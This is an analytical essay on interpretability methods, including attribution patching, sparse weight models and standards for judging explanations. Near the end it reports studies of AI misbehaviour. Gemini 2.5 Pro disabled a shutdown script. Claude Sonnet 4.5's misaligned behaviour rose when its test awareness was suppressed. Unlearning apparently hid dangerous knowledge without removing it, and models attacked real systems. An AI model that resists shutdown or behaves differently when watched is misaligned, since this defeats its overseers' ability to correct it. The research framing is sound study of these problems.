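The word "mechanistic" now has four meanings. In its narrow technical sense, it describes research that finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. In its broad technical sense, it describes any study of a network's weights or activations. The narrow cultural sense covers research from the community that grew up around Olah's work, many of whose members joined because they feared that AI could threaten human survival. The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

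A study that only trains a probe is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Some researchers want an even stricter definition, requiring a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude the original work on induction heads, one of the field's best-known results, because these heads are only part of such a path.

### The charge of reinvention

Language researchers had been examining the insides of models since at least 2016. They trained probes, linked individual neurons to properties such as sentiment, and often checked their findings by changing activations. When Olah's group moved from images to language in 2021, the community around it published mostly on blogs and forums, and newcomers often didn't know about the earlier work. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent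 probing again".

Credit for activation patching, for example, became confused. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a popular guide by Neel Nanda attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, though two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic, but it did not class the 2022 paper that way. That paper had used the technique to edit a model.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms give deeper insight into a model. For Sawant and Krejčí, the difference is that researchers used to ask which inputs or neurons go with an output and now ask what algorithm the network carries out.

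This is a fair defence of the best work on circuits. Language researchers had already described individual attention heads that behave predictably, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together. Researchers can still use old tools to answer a new question, however. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that mechanistic researchers have since taken up gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah's term was meant to exclude.

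### Gradient times input, inside the network

Mechanistic researchers returned to gradients because activation patching is slow. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all of these effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

Here a is a component's activation in the run the researcher wants to patch, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and m is the measure of success, such as the difference between two names' scores. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt, then computes every gradient of m in one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for GPT-2 XL.

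The formula for attribution patching is almost the same as gradient times input, the heatmap method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. That product estimates how much the class score would fall if the pixel turned black. Gradient times input is therefore attribution patching applied to pixels, with a black image as the other input and the sign reversed. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses this parallel to explain why both methods fail when a gradient is zero.

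Suppose m = max(0, a − 1) and a researcher patches a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, because m rises from 0 to 2. But the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives 3 × 0 = 0, and the researcher would conclude that the component doesn't matter. If she patches in the other direction, from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −3, but the true effect is −2.

Integrated gradients, which solved the same problem for pixels, also works here. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 1 for the rest, so its average is ⅔. Multiplying this average by the change of 3 gives the correct answer, 2.

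*Have Faith in Faithfulness* applies this remedy to the connections between components. The remedy is especially useful when the researcher measures how far a patch moves the model's predictions from the original ones. Before the patch, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and ordinary attribution patching can't detect anything.

Attribution inside a network is also older than Nanda's shortcut. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan defined a unit's "conductance" as the amount of attribution that flows through it to the input features. Two of the three had helped invent integrated gradients. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) then showed that conductance is equivalent to a generalised form of integrated gradients. *RelP* (2025) adapted another heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation,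 to search for circuits. It replaces the gradient with rules that distribute a score from layer to layer without changing the total.

### When the estimate is wrong

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggested using real patches to check the components with the largest estimated effects. The check rules out components that only look important, but it doesn't find important ones that the estimate missed, so zero gradients are the more serious problem.

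Attention often causes such misses. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so if one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the activations that determine the weights barely affects them, but a full patch might still move the weight to another token. *AtP* (2024) therefore recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

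*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects with those of real patches and found a fairly weak linear relationship (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect fit). The estimates were also about twice as large as the true effects. Reliability also differs between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects in one of them.

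Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. For a single activation, the true effect of a patch of size δ is

δ × m′(a) + ½ × δ² × m″(a) + a remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, which depends on the slope. The second term depends on the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component itself, but Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from how later layers respond to the patch. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

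They calculate the network's curvature instead, which takes one extra backward pass. On Llama-3.1 8B, a version that repeats the correction at five points along the path reduced the error by up to 82%. A single correction would not fix the estimate in the example with max(0, a − 1), because the slope and curvature are both zero at a = 0. Their theory assumes a smooth function, and this one has a corner. The researcher would have to take several steps to detect the change in slope.

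Correcting the estimates for a few components may be enough. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. Their errors were also consistent, so a few real patches could correct the estimates for other prompts.

### Other shared calculations

Concept vectors, probes and steering all use directions in a layer's activations. If v is the direction for stripes and a is the list of activations for a photograph, a probe estimates the amount of stripes from v · a. Steering changes a to a + cv, where c sets the size of the change. TCAV's sensitivity, the dot product of the zebra score's gradient and v, estimates how much the score changes per unit of c. For the zebra photograph with a sensitivity of 1, adding 0.1v should raise the score by about 0.1. As with attribution patching, the estimate may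 be badly wrong when c is large.

This kind of arithmetic with directions became popular in 2013 with word2vec, a program that represents words as lists of numbers. Saphra and Wiegreffe see its influence in today's steering methods.

Concept discovery and sparse autoencoders are also closely related. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats both as dictionary learning, which approximates a table of activations A by a product:

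A ≈ U × V.

Each row of V is a direction that stands for a concept, and each row of U records how much of every concept one picture contains. The methods differ mainly in what they allow in U. Suppose a patch of a photograph shows a zebra's flank and some grass. Clustering must assign it to a single concept, either stripes or grass. Principal component analysis, an old statistical method, usually describes it with some amount of every concept. The method in *CRAFT* allows only positive amounts, so it might give 0.7 of stripes, 0.4 of grass and little else. A sparse autoencoder also describes the patch with only a few concepts, but it uses a trained network to do so.

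*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same framework and describes the dictionary's entries as concept activation vectors, the directions that TCAV uses. It also gives an example of how the choice of method can hide a concept. If every picture of a dog shows its head, principal component analysis may treat the head as unimportant for the class "dog", because it captures what varies between pictures.

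Occlusion, an early heatmap method, covers part of an image with a grey square and measures how the class score changes. Researchers do much the same thing when they knock out an attention head by replacing its output with its average. Both methods have the same weakness as the blurring test for heatmaps, because the result may change only because the model is reacting to something unfamiliar.

### Proposals for a single framework

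*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes one framework for such methods, based on three techniques: altering something, taking gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. The framework also includes data attribution, which scores training examples. A bank could use it to find which old loan records most influenced a refusal. The table, based on one in the paper, groups some methods by what they calculate.

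| Calculation | Input features | Training examples | Parts of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one item | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Average an item's effect over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use a gradient to estimate the effect | Gradient times input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to many altered versions | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

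The framework can suggest new methods. Zhang and colleagues noted that researchers had used curvature to score input features and training examples but not parts of a network. The correction that Zhang and Wang published the following year uses curvature to score those parts.

Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the three areas have benefited from developing separately, each with its own aims and standards of comparison. They also accept that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't fit their framework. A bigger limitation is that the framework covers only scoring parts. A score for one of GPT-2's name mover heads shows how much the head contributes to the answer, but not that it contributes by copying a name.

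Karimi makes the broader claim that explainable AI as a whole is causal inference in disguise. He calls mechanistic interpretability a case of "successful, exact causal discovery", though he adds that people need simpler causal models than a map of billions of parts. Sarpong and Commey are more cautious about feature attribution. They say most methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference population, and that a causal reading needs assumptions researchers rarely state.

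Causal inference works better for studying networks than for studying borrowers, because researchers can change any number inside a network and see what happens. But even though they know every connection in the network, many simplified algorithms may still fit it, so "exact" is too strong a word for the explanations they produce.

### What the mechanistic researcher adds

Mechanistic explanations differ from feature attributions in the unit they explain. People already know what income is before anyone calculates how much it contributed to a model's score, but an attention head is identified only by a number. Someone has to work out what the head does, and that interpretation can be wrong even if the head's contribution was calculated correctly.

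The interventions also differ. When a bank changes an applicant's income and reruns its model, the effect may travel by any route through the model. Activation patching keeps the prompt the same and changes one intermediate result, and path patching changes one connection, so researchers can locate intermediate steps. Nanda also considers the evidence stronger when patching one activation is enough to restore the right answer than when removing it spoils the answer.

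But patching mainly shows where information is. In the task of choosing between Mary and John, it can show that information about the repeated name moves to the end of the sentence in the middle layers. Nanda points out that two algorithms would fit this result. The model might detect the repetition early and pass that fact on, or it might pass on the name itself and rule out the matching name later. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to find that GPT-2 mostly passes on the name's position.

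A ranked list of attention heads makes the same kind of claim as a ranked list of inputs such as income and missed payments, even though the heads are inside the network. A researcher makes a further claim when she says which steps the heads carry out and predicts what will happen if she changes one of them. Much work described as "mechanistic" offers only a ranked list.

### The same failures in both fields

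| Problem | In the older methods | In the mechanistic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of comparison | Another baseline changed the main reason for a refused loan | Another kind of knockout changed the score of GPT-2's name circuit |
| Random networks | Some heatmaps looked the same after researchers randomised the weights | Autoencoder features from random models received labels that scored about as well |
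| Conflicting answers | Six attribution methods often ranked the same features differently | A tiny logic network had 85 perfect circuits, with many interpretations each |
| Persuasive mistakes | Heatmaps made people trust wrong predictions | "Cats and cars" described a neuron's strongest examples but missed foxes and pool tables |

The shared calculations explain much of the first row. Anyone who measures the effect of removing something, such as a pixel or an attention head, has to decide what to put in its place. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on how to choose the replacement or how to measure the result.

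Tests on random networks have exposed problems with at least three methods, including heatmaps, probes and autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, before the tests on autoencoders, many probes had seemed to extract more information from random representations of language than from trained ones. Heatmaps had failed a similar test in 2018. Researchers could have expected the problem with autoencoders, so this part of the complaint about ignored literature seems justified.

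Conflicting answers are a more serious problem for the mechanistic methods. Two attribution methods may disagree only because they use different baselines, but the 85 circuits all answered the same question correctly, so stating the question more carefully would not have removed the conflict. However, mechanistic researchers can run tests that someone with access only to a model's inputs and outputs cannot.

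### Building a language model that people can read

The old choice between explaining a black box and building a readable model has also returned. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models whose weights were almost all zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was left.

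The team, all at OpenAI, trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance, replacing everything else with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing the circuits from the full models severely harmed performance on the tasks.

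The whole circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text, where the model needs to close the quotation.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on a long nested list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The successful prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than success on the original task, because someone who had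 never seen the circuit would be unlikely to think of the test.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in these and other models. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones.

But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, though more readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took them about a day, even though they chose circuits that looked simple. For more complex tasks, the models still used some nodes with several roles. Rudin's argument that readable models need not be less accurate was about tabular data, and these results give no reason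 to extend it to language.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

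The sparse model is a post hoc explanation when used this way, and Rudin's objection to such explanations applies to it. The sparse model is easier to read than the ordinary model because it is a different model, so someone has to check, for each behaviour, that the two work the same way.

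## By what standard an explanation should be judged

Philosophers and AI researchers have judged explanations by whether they identify a mechanism, whether they have the qualities of a good scientific theory, whether people understand them, and whether they help anyone to act. An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, OpenAI's circuit for closing quotation marks describes a mechanism step by step, but a borrower who asked why a bank had refused her a loan would have little use for that kind of explanation.

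### Finding the mechanism

Many philosophers now think that explanations have to account for things by their causes, because of counterexamples to Carl Hempel's theory, the leading philosophical theory of explanation for much of the twentieth century. Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular facts. In the standard counterexample, someone who knows a flagpole's height and the angle of the sun can work out the length of its shadow. She can just as easily work out the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

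*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, 2000) argued that biologists often explain something by describing its mechanism: its parts, their activities and their organisation. The parts of a heart include muscle and valves, and their activities include contracting and closing. Organisation matters because a heart with its valves the wrong way round would have the same parts but would not pump blood forward. In GPT-2's name circuit, the parts are attention heads, and their activities are attending and copying. The organisation includes the order of the layers, which lets the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from "John" before they copy a name.

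James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a test for causes. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided that the intervention doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Moving a lamp can lengthen a pole's shadow without changing the pole's height, so the shadow's length doesn't cause the height. For Woodward, a good explanation also shows what would have happened if things had been different. Activation patching applies the intervention test almost literally, by replacing an activation inside a model and checking whether the output changes. A probe that reads "grass" from an activation the classifier doesn't use will fail the test, because changing that activation won't change the classifier's output.

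Passing Woodward's test is easier than describing a mechanism. A bank can rerun its model with fewer missed payments and show that they caused a refusal, without knowing any of the steps in between. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that society needs more than this, because people must understand how a trained system works as a whole to judge whether it is safe. They think researchers in explainable AI have followed a divide-and-conquer strategy that doesn't provide this understanding. They want AI researchers to coordinate several methods of discovery, as life scientists do.

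Research on "unlearning" supports them. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then check that it does worse on related questions. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after this training. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who judged these models only by their answers could easily have thought the danger was gone.

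Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) divides the search for a mechanism into three steps. Decomposition splits the network into candidate parts, such as neurons, layers or circuits. Localisation identifies which parts carry out which operations. Recomposition puts the parts back together to show how they produce the behaviour. A ranked list of important attention heads leaves out this last step.

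Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offer a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They define the field as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

- A model-level explanation is about the trained network itself. It doesn't cover the rest of the product, such as a filter that a company adds to block certain answers.
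- An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, such as its activations. The opposite is an epistemic explanation, which is good if it helps someone to understand.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the steps from cause to effect. A correlation between inputs and outputs isn't enough, and neither is a general law.
- A falsifiable explanation makes claims that an experiment could show to be wrong.

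LIME's explanation of a refused loan is falsifiable but not ontic, because the simple linear model that LIME fits doesn't exist inside the bank's model. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 is also falsifiable, and the attribution graph gives good reason to think it is false.

The definition doesn't guarantee that people can understand what researchers find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat people's ability to understand it as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true.

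In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that advanced AI models can be usefully explained through their internal mechanisms. They compare the models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of components with many weak connections between them. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following each molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, while an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

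They think the field's record supports this. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, those parts did the task less well, so the researchers could explain only some of the model's behaviour.

The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, such as closing quotation marks, because most of the model's weights may have little to do with it. The argument still applies in full to a regulator who needs to rule out every dangerous mechanism, since she can't choose which behaviours to have explained.

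Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can change these patterns to alter how a model behaves, so explanations based on them can pass Woodward's test even if nobody knows the steps that connect the patterns to the behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Iwan Williams, Ninell Oldenburg and colleagues, argues that several levels of explanation are legitimate, which leaves room for both approaches. A surgeon may explain a heart's failure by a leaking valve and a biochemist by the chemistry of its muscle cells, and neither explanation makes the other unnecessary. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on explanations in terms of neurons, but an explanation still needs to be tested at the level it describes.

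The name circuit does well by the standard of mechanism, because Wang and colleagues identified its parts, their activities and their organisation, and tested them by intervention, though they left the MLPs unexplained. Guided backpropagation's heatmap of a bird does badly, because it identifies no steps in the computation and looks the same when every weight in the network is random.

### The qualities of a good theory

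Several explanations can pass the same intervention tests, as the 85 perfect circuits in the tiny logic network did. When tests leave more than one theory possible, scientists often prefer the one that is simplest or explains the most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to networks in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which draws its list of explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

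One is Bayesian, and judges an explanation E by how probable it is given the data D:

P(E | D) ∝ P(D | E) × P(E).

The first term on the right favours precision. Suppose one label for a neuron narrows its strongest image to 20 in a collection, while a vaguer label narrows it to 500, and neither favours any image within its group. If the strongest image belongs to both groups, the precise label gave it a probability of 1/20 and the vague one 1/500, so the result favours the precise label by a factor of 25. If the same thing happens with a second, independent collection, the factor rises to 625. The second term, P(E), is how plausible the explanation was before anyone saw the data, and it can favour simplicity. A label that listed every image known to activate the neuron would fit the data perfectly, but its P(E) should be very low.

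Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards for judging a theory, where fruitfulness means that it leads to new discoveries. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone has gone to the underworld would work just as well with a different goddess or a different journey. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because a different tilt would produce different seasons. The nomological tradition, which comes from Hempel, looks for general laws, so in interpretability it would favour principles that hold across many networks.

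Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that compact proofs, a method Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, take account of many of these virtues. Researchers using the method try to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. For example, a model that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has nearly 17 million possible inputs, and the crude proof is to run the model on all of them. A researcher who understands how the model compares numbers can skip most of this work and write a shorter proof. If she has misunderstood the mechanism or left out part of it, the accuracy she can prove will be lower than the real figure. The length of the proof therefore measures how simple the explanation is, and the gap between the proven and the real accuracy measures how well it fits. So far, researchers have mostly done this for very small models.

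The main objection to judging by virtues is that a simple, wide-ranging explanation may be false. Researchers also have no agreed measure of simplicity for networks, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list among the problems to solve. The virtues also conflict, and Kuhn accepted that scientists who share them can weigh them differently. Two researchers could therefore rank the same circuits in opposite orders, each citing a legitimate virtue.

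The virtues still help us judge explanations of the cat and car neuron. "V shape" is simpler than "cats and cars", and has more scope because it also covers fox faces and a pool table. Nanda complains that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, which amounts to saying that such labels are easy to vary. If an auditor can stretch a label to fit any new case, it is no longer precise enough to be useful. The two-path explanation of how Claude adds does better. Its last-digit feature also accounts for a year in a journal citation, which has no obvious connection to addition. The explanation is also hard to vary, because it predicted exactly how that year would change when the researchers replaced the feature.

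### Whether people understand it

Miller's survey treated explanation as something one person gives to another. On that view, an explanation fails if the recipient doesn't understand it. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, set out to count how many papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. They compare a method that hasn't been tested on people to a signal that nobody may have received.

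They found 18,254 papers in Scopus, a database of research publications, and kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user test". Three people judged whether each of these papers had tested its method in an experiment with people. Comparing results with labels that people had written did not count. They excluded 16 papers as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested their method on people.

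The 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, a news article, gives the number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7%.) Suh told the laboratory that the team had expected 30 or 40%.

The real share is probably much higher, because the researchers read only the 253 papers that their search found and counted all the others as untested. The search looked for "user" or "human" directly before a word such as "test", "trial" or "evaluation", but not "study". A paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 50 doctors" would therefore count as untested unless another phrase matched.

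Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. But they also cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. That is almost 30 times the figure Suh and colleagues reported, though leading conferences may not be typical. Their finding about the 237 papers they read and judged relevant is more reliable. All of these papers used the vocabulary of human testing, but 46% had not tested their method on anyone.

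Some of the tests were poor too. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't say how many people took part. Others used two or three experts, or recruited students when the method was for doctors or pilots. Some asked only whether participants thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Suh and colleagues compare releasing an untested explanation method to selling a drug without clinical trials. They make an exception for work that uses explanations to discover scientific principles, because experts can check the principles directly.

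An explanation usually has to be simpler than the model for people to understand it, and Rudin objects that it must then be wrong somewhere. Will Fleisher answers this objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists often learn from models they know to be false, which philosophers call idealisations. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules are points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed can may burst when it gets hot. Fleisher argues that a post hoc explanation can work the same way. LIME's linear model misrepresents how a bank's model calculates a score, but it may still give people a real understanding of what made the difference for one applicant.

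This is a good defence of simplification in general, but it depends on knowing where an idealisation fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures, and they can measure by how much. An applicant refused by a bank seldom knows how far from her own case LIME's model still holds. If the bank tells her, and has checked by rerunning its own model over that range, she has a useful idealisation. With Shapley values, she can't reliably work out even whether earning more would help.

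Human testing also has a limit. People may feel that they understand an explanation when they don't, so the choice of test matters. *HIVE* tested whether participants could spot wrong predictions using Grad-CAM's heatmaps, and the heatmaps did badly. The method might well have passed if participants had been asked whether the heatmaps were clear.

### Whether anyone can use it

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether people need to understand the model. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. They can often pursue those ends directly, for example by looking for bias in a lender's decisions and in the data behind them. Krishnan thinks that people who talk of a "black box problem" treat one possible solution,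 making the model interpretable, as though it were the problem, and so overlook other solutions.

Her argument works best when people can see whether they have achieved their goal. Orgad and colleagues doubt that testing alone could ever establish that a model has no deceptive abilities or hidden triggers for bad behaviour. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested during Anthropic's audit, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anyone judging the model only by its original outputs would have reached the wrong conclusion.

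Orgad and colleagues accept Krishnan's emphasis on ends but want to keep interpretability. They call a piece of work actionable if its findings guide actions that serve goals outside interpretability, and they rate it on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work describes the action, and ranges from "This could inform safety research" at the low end to instructions that someone else could follow. Validation is how good the evidence is that the action helps.

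They rate the work on GPT-2's name circuit low on both dimensions but credit it with laying the groundwork for later research. Some proposals, such as certain ways to make training more efficient, are concrete but untested. One study that scores high on both dimensions used concept vectors to find new ideas in a chess program and teach them to human players.

Little research reaches that level, in their view, partly because researchers have weak incentives to aim for it. Journals and conferences accept papers for their new methods, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, about 22% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. Many methods also need a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models rarely release.

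### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team applies a similar standard to its own work. In December 2025, it announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It now wants most projects to have a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the project's real aim. For example, one group of researchers can give a model a hidden goal and test whether another group can discover it.

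Nanda and colleagues blame a lack of practical tests for their slow progress on sparse autoencoders in 2024. Researchers had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a few features. Better scores were hard to interpret because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team says it learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests, even though the results were mostly disappointing.

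The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. Its researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation, but its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. The researchers found and tested this explanation without examining the model's activations. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

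A proxy task can mislead as well. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has put more effort into work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down; Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents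 such as its models' attacks on real systems, where it matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

These decisions partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had urged the field to expect less from complete reverse-engineering. But in May 2025 they also called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", and the audit of Sonnet 4.5 has since produced a clear practical return. The audit does support their preference for a higher level of analysis, because the researchers steered the model along a direction in its activations without tracing a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

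### The case for basic research

Usefulness is hard to judge in advance. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. If they had considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years, they might have chosen something else. The commenter worried that asking researchers to justify their work by its impact steers them away from the most important discoveries.

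Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be right and say they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. But they expect the field to have too much curiosity-driven work, because researchers find it the most appealing, and they think the next researcher should probably choose something more practical. Their new priorities still include basic science, and they suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, then checking whether the findings make anything possible. Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which they consider unusually successful at exploration, uses practical tasks mainly as a final check.

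Cammarata thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his comparison with a jigsaw or a crossword, where each piece limits what the others can be. On this view, a researcher who looks straight for "deception" starts with a human word that may not match anything in the network, and would do better to map the surrounding neurons first and see what deceptive behaviour is made of. Cammarata calls the most ambitious version of this idea highly speculative, and thezvi thinks the essay is important but doubts that it shows interpretability will soon be solved.

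The technical cases give some support to both sides. Concept bottleneck models do well by the standard of use, because an expert can correct the value of a named concept. The name circuit has no comparable use, since there was no practical need for GPT-2 small to choose better between Mary and John. Yet researchers have since used the same task in ways that Wang and colleagues could hardly have listed as actions in 2022: to expose weaknesses in faithfulness scores and causal abstraction, and to compare methods for finding circuits in larger models.
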